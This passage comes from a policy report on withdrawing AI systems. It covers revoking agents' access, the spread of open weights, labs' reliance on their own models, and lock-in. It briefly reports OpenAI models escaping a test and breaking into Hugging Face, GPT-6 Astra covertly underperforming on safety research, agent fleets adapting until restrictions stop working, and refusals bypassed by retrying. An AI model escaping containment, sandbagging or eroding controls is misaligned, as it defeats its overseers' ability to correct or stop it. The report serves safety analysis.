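T covers only the connections on the list. If the agent had a thirteenth connection that nobody recorded, with a key that never expires, its access could last indefinitely. T also measures only access, so it doesn't include jobs that services have already accepted. A payment the agent scheduled for Friday could still go out after the agent loses access. A drill should therefore record the agent's last completed action as well as its last successful sign-in.

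### Standards and guidance

South considers existing OAuth methods good enough for an agent that uses several tools inside one company while its user is present. They work less well when agents run unattended, pass tasks to each other or cross company boundaries. South calls revocation across chains of agents a largely unsolved problem. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework would let companies notify each other of a revocation almost immediately, but every service in the chain has to support it. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. If a token allows 20 payments, the agent can't make more than 20 with it, however long revocation takes.

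NIST is at an earlier stage. In a February 2026 concept paper, it asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and proposed a project to produce a practical guide. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the outline of a November talk on NIST's next steps, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on the subject.

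In September, NIST (2026) and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, finalised more general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens in federal cloud systems, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes closer to addressing emergency revocation. It recommends inventories, credential management, regular drills and ways to stop an agent quickly. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

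For agents that stay within one company's systems, most of the delay in the twelve-connection example comes from poor record-keeping and shared keys. The company can fix both without waiting for a new standard.

### How many organisations could do it

The most independent figures come from a poll of more than 3,400 people by ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit, security and privacy professionals. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% didn't know, 32% thought it would take at most an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process that it tested regularly. So at least 20% of respondents expected to stop a system within an hour but didn't report having such a process.

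The 56% doesn't mean that most organisations would be slow, because an auditor may not know the answer even if a colleague in IT does. The question was also about halting AI systems in general, which may be much quicker than revoking all of an agent's access.

Surveys specifically about agents mostly involve companies that sell agent security. Token Security, for example, paid for the survey behind Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) and helped write the questions. Of the 418 IT and security professionals surveyed, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year, so at least half were confident and had also found an unknown agent. An organisation that searches carefully will find more agents than one that never looks, so the 82% partly reflects good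 practice. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, which is probably a better sign of how many are ready to revoke access.

Other surveys report similar results. Strata reports that 21% of organisations keep a real-time inventory of their agents. SecurityBrief reports that in the Oasis survey, 14% had fully automated the creation and removal of AI identities, while 27% did it entirely by hand. The surveys rely on what people say about their own organisations, and none of the published surveys cited here timed an actual revocation. Measuring T for a random sample of agents would provide much stronger evidence.

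### When agents rely on each other

Revoking one agent's access may not remove an ability that a group of agents has together. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, call a multi-agent system reversible if an authorised supervisor can withdraw one of the group's abilities, keep it withdrawn while the agents adapt, and later restart useful cooperation based on new evidence and authority. A system can meet this definition even if the agents keep what they have learned, because the definition concerns what the group can do.

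Han and Boyle's example is a delivery fleet in which some agents plan routes and others check them, send out vehicles or repair communications. At first every delivery needs a new route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it. Over time the checkers save old routes and the repair agents learn to restore broken links. Deliveries get faster and every agent stays within its permissions. When the supervisor next withholds routes into a region, vehicles still enter it on saved ones. They describe such a restriction as "operable but ineffective".

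One proposal is to add a new restriction before the old one stops working. In the fleet, the system that sends out vehicles could require a current authorisation for each region. An acceptable restriction must keep the risk of the forbidden outcome at or below a ceiling, ε, and useful work at or above a floor, u. For illustration, ε could be 1% and u could be 90% of normal deliveries to other regions. The system remains controllable as long as at least one available restriction meets both conditions.

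| Restriction | Risk that a vehicle enters the closed region | Deliveries elsewhere | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding routes, before the agents learn | 0.5% | 95% | Yes |
| Withholding routes, after they learn | 40% | 95% | No |
| Requiring a current authorisation | 0.8% | 92% | Yes |
| Shutting down the whole fleet | 0% | 0% | No |

An audit of permissions would miss the change in the second row, because no agent has exceeded its permissions. To detect it, the supervisor would have to close a region as a test and count the vehicles that enter. Han and Boyle also suggest keeping a "revocability record" for each restriction, listing its assumptions and the events that should trigger a new test. For the fleet, these events would include any new communication link and any agent passing on its authority to send vehicles.

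They also want to separate the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it. Restricting a system needs less evidence than restoring it, so approved restrictions could take effect immediately, while restoration would need new evidence and independent approval. This would make emergency action easier, but a mistaken restriction could last longer.

*From Emergence to Reversibility* is a research proposal and reports no experiments. The risk in its definition is the worst case over all the ways the agents might adapt, but a test covers only the adaptations that occur during the test. Han and Boyle also leave open what to do when the agents belong to several organisations and no administrator controls all of them. NIST similarly excludes outside agents from untrusted sources from the first phase of its project.

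## How far released model weights spread

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the files, run them without permission, change them and pass them on. Nobody keeps a list of who has them, whereas staff who revoke an agent's access can at least check with the services that granted it.

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, update the safeguards on copies people already have, or withdraw the model. Users can remove the safeguards, though sometimes they don't need to. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals just by trying again.

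After publishing a model's weights, the developer can remove the web page that offers them. This stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect copies on other people's computers. The last reliable chance to withdraw the model is therefore before its weights go online. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, which would leave at most 11 days to withdraw it reliably.

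### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, is still available after two attempts to remove it. When the company Runway first published it on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, its rival Stability AI called this a leak and asked for a takedown. Stability AI later withdrew the request, as Hugging Face's *Report: Legal issue(s)* records, and the model stayed up.

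The second attempt came in August 2024, when Runway deleted its own Hugging Face page for the model. David Thiel, a Stanford researcher, had called for withdrawing image models that were trained on a dataset containing child abuse images and could still produce such imagery. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the deletion a "planned deprecation" of work it no longer maintained. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) names Civitai as another site hosting the model.

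For users, the deletion was much like an ordinary model retirement. The old address returned a "not found" error. One user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for access for a training project and got a link to another page with the same content. Copies turned up under several names. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, by flishh, offers a mirror of Runway's page, and *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, by ZXC172, offers an "archival re-upload". A third copy, in hyliu's *sd1.5backup*, is a 15.2-gigabyte file called "runway", which a search for the model's full name could easily miss. The hosting company DeepInfra kept offering the model to customers who didn't want to run it themselves.

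Download figures suggest that people had little trouble finding these copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranked model pages created on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. A page called "stable-diffusion-v1-5" came second with 2.4%, behind DeepSeek-R1 with 2.8%. Another, with "archive" added to the name, had 1.1%. Both must be re-uploads, since the original model was released in 2022.

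In this case only the developer acted. Hugging Face could also have searched for copies and deleted them. But when one site bans models, users often move the files to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that after Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Meta's LLaMA leak of 2023 is now mainly of historical interest. Meta had shared the weights with approved researchers, and shortly afterward someone posted them for anyone to download. Meta released the weights of its next Llama models itself, so better, legal replacements were soon available.

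### The chance that no copy remains

If n people hold copies of a model and each independently deletes their copy with probability q, the chance that no copy remains is qⁿ.

| Chance that each holder deletes | 10 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Popular models probably have far more than 1,000 holders. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists 24.8 million downloads of DeepSeek-R1 by May 2026. If only one download in 10,000 left a lasting copy with a separate person, the model would have 2,480 holders. For a 50% chance that all of them delete their copies, each would have to do so with a probability of 99.97%.

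In practice, people who hold copies of a model don't act independently. A law against possessing it could persuade most of them to delete their copies at once, which would improve the odds of eliminating every copy. But if even one person is determined to keep a copy, the chance is zero, and that copy can supply everyone who deleted theirs. Some people are deliberately making it easy to keep and share copies. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models through peer-to-peer sharing, in which users send each other the files and no central host can delete them.

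A government could more realistically aim to stop most of a model's use. To judge whether it had succeeded, it would need to know how widely the model had spread and where people were running it.

### What downloads measure

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal download logs to analyse 851,000 models with 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads.

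Even after this cleaning, automatic downloads by software inflated the counts for old models. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M during its own tests. For many of their results, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. This cutoff is reasonable for measuring popularity but poor for planning a withdrawal, because it leaves out old models that people still use.

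Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models and counted any request for a model's files, so repeated automatic downloads raise their totals. They found 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. They also report over 3 billion downloads for the same models. The two totals may differ because they filtered suspicious spikes out of only one.

Download counts can also greatly understate the number of copies. A company that downloads a model once and installs it on 1,000 servers counts as one download. People who get the files from another site, such as the Chinese repository ModelScope, don't count at all. Longpre and colleagues covered only models that were still public when they collected the data, so their dataset would not include Runway's original page, whose past downloads an investigator would want to know. A regulator that may later need these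 figures should save them while the page is still up.

Most downloads go to few enough models that a regulator could watch them. theCUBE Research reports that public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, but that 1.5% of them (about 44,000) accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

### Descendants, hosts and products

People also spread a model by making new versions of it. They may fine-tune it for a task, or compress it by storing each weight less precisely so that it runs on a smaller computer. A compressed version does nearly everything the original does, so withdrawing only the original would achieve little. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups specialising in such repackaging accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models.

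The largest family is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. By August the narrower count had reached 151,448 and was growing by 180 to 210 a day, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research.

Some derivatives are adapters, small files of changes that do nothing without the original weights. Lambert and Brand count adapters but leave out versions repackaged for home computers, which makes sense for studying where new development happens. Someone planning a withdrawal would need to leave out adapters and count the repackaged versions, because those contain the whole model.

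These counts rely mostly on what uploaders report. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) built family trees for 1.86 million models from Hugging Face's metadata and from model cards, the descriptions that uploaders write. If an uploader names no parent model, the tree has a gap. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a method for inferring which models descend from which, but the method assumes that no intermediate model is missing. That assumption would be false if a company fine-tuned Qwen, kept the result private and published only a second version built on it, or if an intermediate model had been deleted.

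Hosting is easier to observe, because hosting companies know which models they serve. Some of the only public data come from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts. These data reflect use that download counts miss. For example, MiMo-V2-Flash, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released in December 2025, was handling 27.2% of the open-model text on OpenRouter by January, without a matching rise in downloads. But the data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, and Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter's customers too unusual to represent the wider market.

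Use inside products is the hardest to measure. A model built into a phone app or a factory machine may never contact a server, and its maker has no general duty to report it. Hugging Face says over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, have verified accounts on its site, but an account doesn't show that a company has put a model into any product. The supplier registers that European banks must keep would be a better template for such data if they recorded the weights inside each product.

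### The rise of Chinese models

All these measures show Chinese developers gaining ground, though they disagree about how much.

| Source | What it counts | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of models of all kinds created in the year to August 2025 | 17% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads in the year to early 2026 | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
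| Lambert and Brand | New derivatives of those models, February 2026 | 70% |
| Lambert and Brand | Open-model text processed through OpenRouter, January 2026 | 73% |

The lowest figure includes image and speech models. Repackaged models also seem to be credited to whoever repackaged them, so a compressed Qwen model from an international volunteer group would not count as Chinese. The higher figures are better evidence about language models. According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models.

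*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, attributes the growth to most Chinese labs' decision to publish their weights and charge low prices. Wide adoption then leads to improvements, which attract more users.

The spread of released weights limits what an order like the one against Fable 5 could do. US officials could tell American hosts to drop Qwen, but they have no comparable power over Alibaba, and even Alibaba can't recall the weights. In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering a ban on the top Chinese models, according to an Axios report cited in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban but wanted the government to test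 all models above a certain level of ability before release. Testing before release fits the problem better, because a ban imposed after the weights are published mostly affects people who obey it.

### Whether old weights stop mattering

Stray copies are less worrying partly because people move on to better models. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If most users of a faulty model have switched within months, recalling the remaining copies may bring little benefit.

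That argument works when a model is harmful only because it is popular, such as one that gives many people bad medical advice. It is much weaker when a few people want the model for something dangerous. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was two years old and far behind newer image generators when Runway deleted it, but those newer models didn't make it any less able to produce abuse images. Hacking is somewhere in between, because an old model becomes less useful as companies fix the flaws it can find.

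Controlling hardware is another option, because a copy does nothing until someone runs it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). If each is compressed to half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A government could require companies that own or rent out such chips to refuse to run the model. This could stop large-scale use, but copies would remain, since the files would fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

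Even that control does not cover smaller models. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which after similar compression need about 5 gigabytes or less and can run on a good laptop. These models are weaker but improve quickly. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists a 2025 analysis which found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Controlling large computers may therefore delay wide access to an ability by about a year.

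### How far open models trail closed ones

Withdrawing a closed model can keep an ability from the public only until open models catch up. If open models are six months behind, anyone may be able to download a model about as capable six months after the closed model's release.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability, best open model (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
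| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking ability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a gap in general ability twice as large as Epoch's, partly because it tested a single model while Epoch used whichever open models were best at the time. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the private figures are probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

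A four-month lag can still mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI measured the difference as 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the recent jump in hacking ability by closed models such as Mythos Preview. Open models can do harm even while they trail closed ones. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

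### Protection for the customer

Customers have a reason to choose open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them. One benefit of open weights, according to AISI, is that providers can't change or deprecate the model that users build on. The Fable 5 shutdown gave companies a strong reason to want a fallback model that runs on their own computers.

Hugging Face needed an open-weight model in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into its systems. Perrigo reports that a closed model refused to help investigate, and that Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model. The refusal was a safeguard against hackers, but it also hindered a victim's investigation.

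Suppose a hospital saves the weights of an open model and tests it as a fallback for a closed one. If the closed provider withdraws its model, the hospital can switch the same day and lose little output. If researchers then find a dangerous fault in the open model, the hospital can stop using it but can't make others stop. The fallback makes withdrawing a model less disruptive for the hospital, but nobody can measure how long society would take to withdraw the open model, because nobody can observe the last request it answers.

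## How AI developers depend on their own models

Nobody can recall published weights, but a developer that keeps its weights private can still switch its model off. That developer is also probably one of the model's heaviest users. Its engineers may need the model to write code, find faults, run evaluations and build the next version, and they need this help most when a model has gone wrong. After the June shutdown, for example, Anthropic needed a new classifier before Fable 5 could return. A developer that can make such repairs only with the faulty model has a strong reason to keep using it internally after withdrawing it from customers.

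### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its shared software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Claude also checks every proposed change for bugs. Anthropic tested this review on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude.ai.

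Other figures are harder to compare. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported statements by individual engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI, who may not be typical of their colleagues. One of them, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said he had not written any code for more than two months. Google DeepMind described a narrower contribution in May 2025, saying that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its Gemini models, had made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut the total training time by 1%.

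Claude is much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

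Anthropic asked its models to suggest the next step at points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A lab that lost its models would therefore probably still know which experiments to run, but would run them much more slowly.

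### Lines of code and lost work

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that faster coding can raise output only so far if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck. Suppose an engineer spends half the day coding and half in meetings and planning, and each new piece of code needs the same amount of both. Even if coding took no time, the engineer could only double their output. To reach eight times the output this way, coding would have had to fill 87.5% of the day before AI. More likely, AI also sped up the other work, or engineers now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

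Some of the work people do with AI may be optional, and a company can give up optional work with little loss if a model is withdrawn. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of AI use, because people may finish many more tasks when AI does them quickly, even though those tasks would not otherwise have been worth doing.

A March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff came closer to measuring dependence. Respondents estimated how much they produced with the Mythos Preview model compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much. Taken literally, this means output on those projects would fall by about 75% without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

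Work that starts as an extra can also become necessary. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of 1,000, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Those fixes would remain if Claude were withdrawn. But if the software has grown so large that it needs repairs on this scale every month, the lasting loss L would include the repairs that nobody could make any more. One employee told colleagues about days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", which suggests that some staff would struggle to maintain what they have built with Claude.

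An experiment that takes AI away can miss the work that depends on it most. In a productivity study of software developers, METR (2026) found that the tasks where developers expected AI to help most tended to be missing from its data, and concluded that it had probably underestimated the productivity gain. A lab that wants to test its own dependence should therefore choose the tasks itself, before anyone knows which ones staff will have to do without AI.

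### What METR measured

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, the period given in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

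A rough estimate from these figures is that Anthropic's pace would be 40% lower without AI. If the earlier pace is 1 and the current pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without it would be 1.2. But METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

| Current pace compared with before | Pace without AI's share | Fall |
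|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.02 | 7% |
| 1.4 times | 1.08 | 23% |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 40% |
| 2.9 times | 1.38 | 52% |

The true loss could be larger, because Anthropic's staff already used some AI in the earlier period. It could be smaller for work without clear right answers, which METR's figures mostly leave out.

Outsiders can't properly check the estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic had also sounded more certain in public than in private. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its private account that it had plausibly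 passed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that account.

Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two to define dramatic acceleration, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In its stock-market filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and had not seen the redacted evidence. The threshold measures how fast research moves, so a company could cross it and still be able to work without its newest model, or depend heavily on that model while its research hardly sped up.

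METR also tests publicly available models on tasks relevant to AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, this length has reached up to 27 hours.

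Models did much worse when METR asked them to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is mildly reassuring about withdrawal because it suggests labs still need people who can design safety tests. But a lab might have too few people to run those tests and mark the answers by hand.

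Relying on a model for checking is also risky while the model is available. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had done weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it. A lab whose models do most of its checking could therefore miss a reason to withdraw one of them.

### The June order inside Anthropic

The June order barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which could have shown how much a developer relies on its newest models. But Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how many employees this affected, what they used instead or how much work they lost. Its other models stayed available, so these employees could still work with AI.

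If Anthropic let its American employees go on using the two models, it could compare their output with that of its foreign employees before, during and after the order. If the foreign employees' output fell more, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the short-term effect of losing the newest model. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups work on the same projects, so a delay to a foreign employee's code could also hold up an American colleague.

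### What later models inherit

A model can influence later models even after its developer has completely stopped running it. It may write examples that its successor learns from, or grade the successor's answers during training, which rewards the kinds of answers it scores highly. It may also write the software that trains and tests the successor. Anthropic warns that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour that conflicts with their developers' intentions, could compound as models build their successors.

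Suppose a developer uses model A to help build model B, and B to help build model C. The developer then discovers that A, when grading code, gave high marks to programs that looked tidy but skipped a security check. Customers stopped using A months ago, and the developer now shuts down its last internal copy, but it still has to check B and C because A's grading errors may have affected both.

| What A contributed | How it could affect C | What to check |
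|---|---|---|
| Training examples for B | The developer reuses them for C, or B writes similar ones | Find A's examples, then retrain a small model without them and compare |
| Grades for B's answers | B learns A's preference and applies it when grading C | Have people grade a sample of the answers again |
| Code for training and testing | The same software trains and tests C | Review the code that A wrote |
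| Test results that supported B's release | The developer judges C by comparing it with B | Repeat the tests with a different judge |

Anthropic can estimate how much of its code Claude wrote, but it says its method has gaps. To trace a fault in A, the developer would also need records of which version of the model produced each piece of code, training example and grade.

The number of checks grows quickly with the number of model generations. Three generations have three links between an earlier model and a later one: A to B, B to C and A to C. Checking each link for four kinds of contribution takes 12 checks. Five generations have ten links and need 40 checks.

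The developer would probably want to use C to speed this up, but C may have inherited the fault. Suppose A's code contains 1,000 security flaws and A's own review missed 100 of them. An independent reviewer that also misses a tenth of flaws would leave about ten. If C misses exactly the same flaws as A, all 100 would remain.

A fault from A may not persist in C, because later training may correct it or the developer may have filtered out the bad examples for other reasons. If C passes well-designed independent tests for the fault, the developer has good reason to keep C. If C fails, the developer could try to train the fault out or rebuild B and C without A's contributions, but rebuilding would cost far more than switching A off.

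### Revenue and spending commitments

Developers also depend on their models for money. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company has also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The burden may be lighter than this suggests, because the payments are spread over many years and revenue has been growing fast.

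The commitments still make withdrawal harder, since a developer may have to keep paying for computers after withdrawing the model whose revenue was supposed to cover them. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was about $185 million a day. If one model brought in half of this and all its users stopped paying, a three-week withdrawal would cost the company about $1.9 billion in revenue. The loss would be smaller if customers moved to its other models.

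Anthropic has accepted some commercial costs for safety. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But delaying a model gives up future income, while withdrawing one that customers already pay for would reduce the income Anthropic is using to pay its bills. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November, and they would see the fall in the next quarterly results.

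### The proposed waiting period

Waiting before using a new model to develop the next one gives a developer time to find faults before a successor can inherit them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a legal waiting period as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models improve the next generation of models. A developer could not use a significantly more capable model to make future frontier models more capable for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend the period.

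Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen. The Straits Times took the difference as a sign that AI companies are under pressure to satisfy investors.

Suppose a developer finds a serious fault in a new model after 30 days of internal use. Under a 60-day wait, the model would not yet have helped to make a successor more capable. Under a 14-day wait, the developer would have 16 days of the model's code, training data and grades to check. Neither wait would help much with a fault that took six months to appear. The wait also makes staff go on building with the previous model, which keeps a tested fallback for that work.

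The rule would be hard to write. Amodei accepts that self-improvement covers a broad range of activities, from writing routine code for filtering data to building a successor without human help, so someone would have to decide which of these count as enhancing a model's capabilities. The proposal also seems to allow a developer to use the new model for safety tests on its successor during the wait, so a faulty model could still influence the decision to release the next one.

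*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supports waiting periods but considers 60 to 90 days too short. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. The group thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. It wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable.

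The forecasts are very uncertain. The one for 60 to 90 days also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a developer that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait.

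## What earlier technologies show about lock-in

Waiting periods for new models address Collingridge's dilemma, which the British researcher David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. At first a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

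*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and power. Any of them can fail, so the dilemma doesn't always hold. Tests may reveal a harm early, for example, or one company may keep the power to stop a technology long after it has spread. To get around the dilemma, Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options open, choose technologies that still work tolerably when people make mistakes, and manage how entrenched a technology becomes. He also preferred many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

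### How an early lead can decide a market

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) offers one explanation of why change gets harder. In its model, two technologies compete, and each improves as more people adopt it. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, but they also consider how many people already use each.

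Suppose there are two kinds of machine, A and B. Each buyer values their preferred kind at $100 and the other at $75, and either kind is worth $10 more to them for every earlier buyer who chose it.

| Buyer | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Buys | Running total, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $100 | $75 | A | 1–0 |
| 2 | A | $110 | $75 | A | 2–0 |
| 3 | B | $95 | $100 | B | 2–1 |
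| 4 | A | $120 | $85 | A | 3–1 |
| 5 | A | $130 | $85 | A | 4–1 |
| 6 | B | $115 | $110 | A | 5–1 |

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead between two machines, A and B, as a random walk that ends when either is three sales ahead. From then on, that machine's popularity outweighs any buyer's preference. For example, if A has this lead after five sales, the sixth buyer will buy A even if they prefer B, and so will everyone after that. At the start, A and B each have a 50% chance of winning. If the first buyer prefers A, A's chance rises to 67%, and with a lead of two it is 83%.

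Reversing the outcome soon becomes expensive. After the fifth purchase, a $6 discount on B would win back buyers who prefer it. If the next 100 people all buy A, the discount would have to exceed $1,005. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur concluded that small subsidies can't revive a technology that has been shut out, while large ones can drive out the dominant one.

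The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, which Puffert sets out in *Path Dependence*, the first buyer gets 10 units of benefit from A and 4 from B. After 90 purchases each, A would give 19 units and B would give 31. Everyone still chooses A, because nobody wants to be among B's early buyers.

Economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that the owner of technology B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. That strategy works if somebody owns B and can foresee how good it will become. Arthur's result also depends on buyers choosing only once, and on the benefits of popularity continuing to grow. If those benefits level off, both technologies can share the market.

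### The QWERTY dispute

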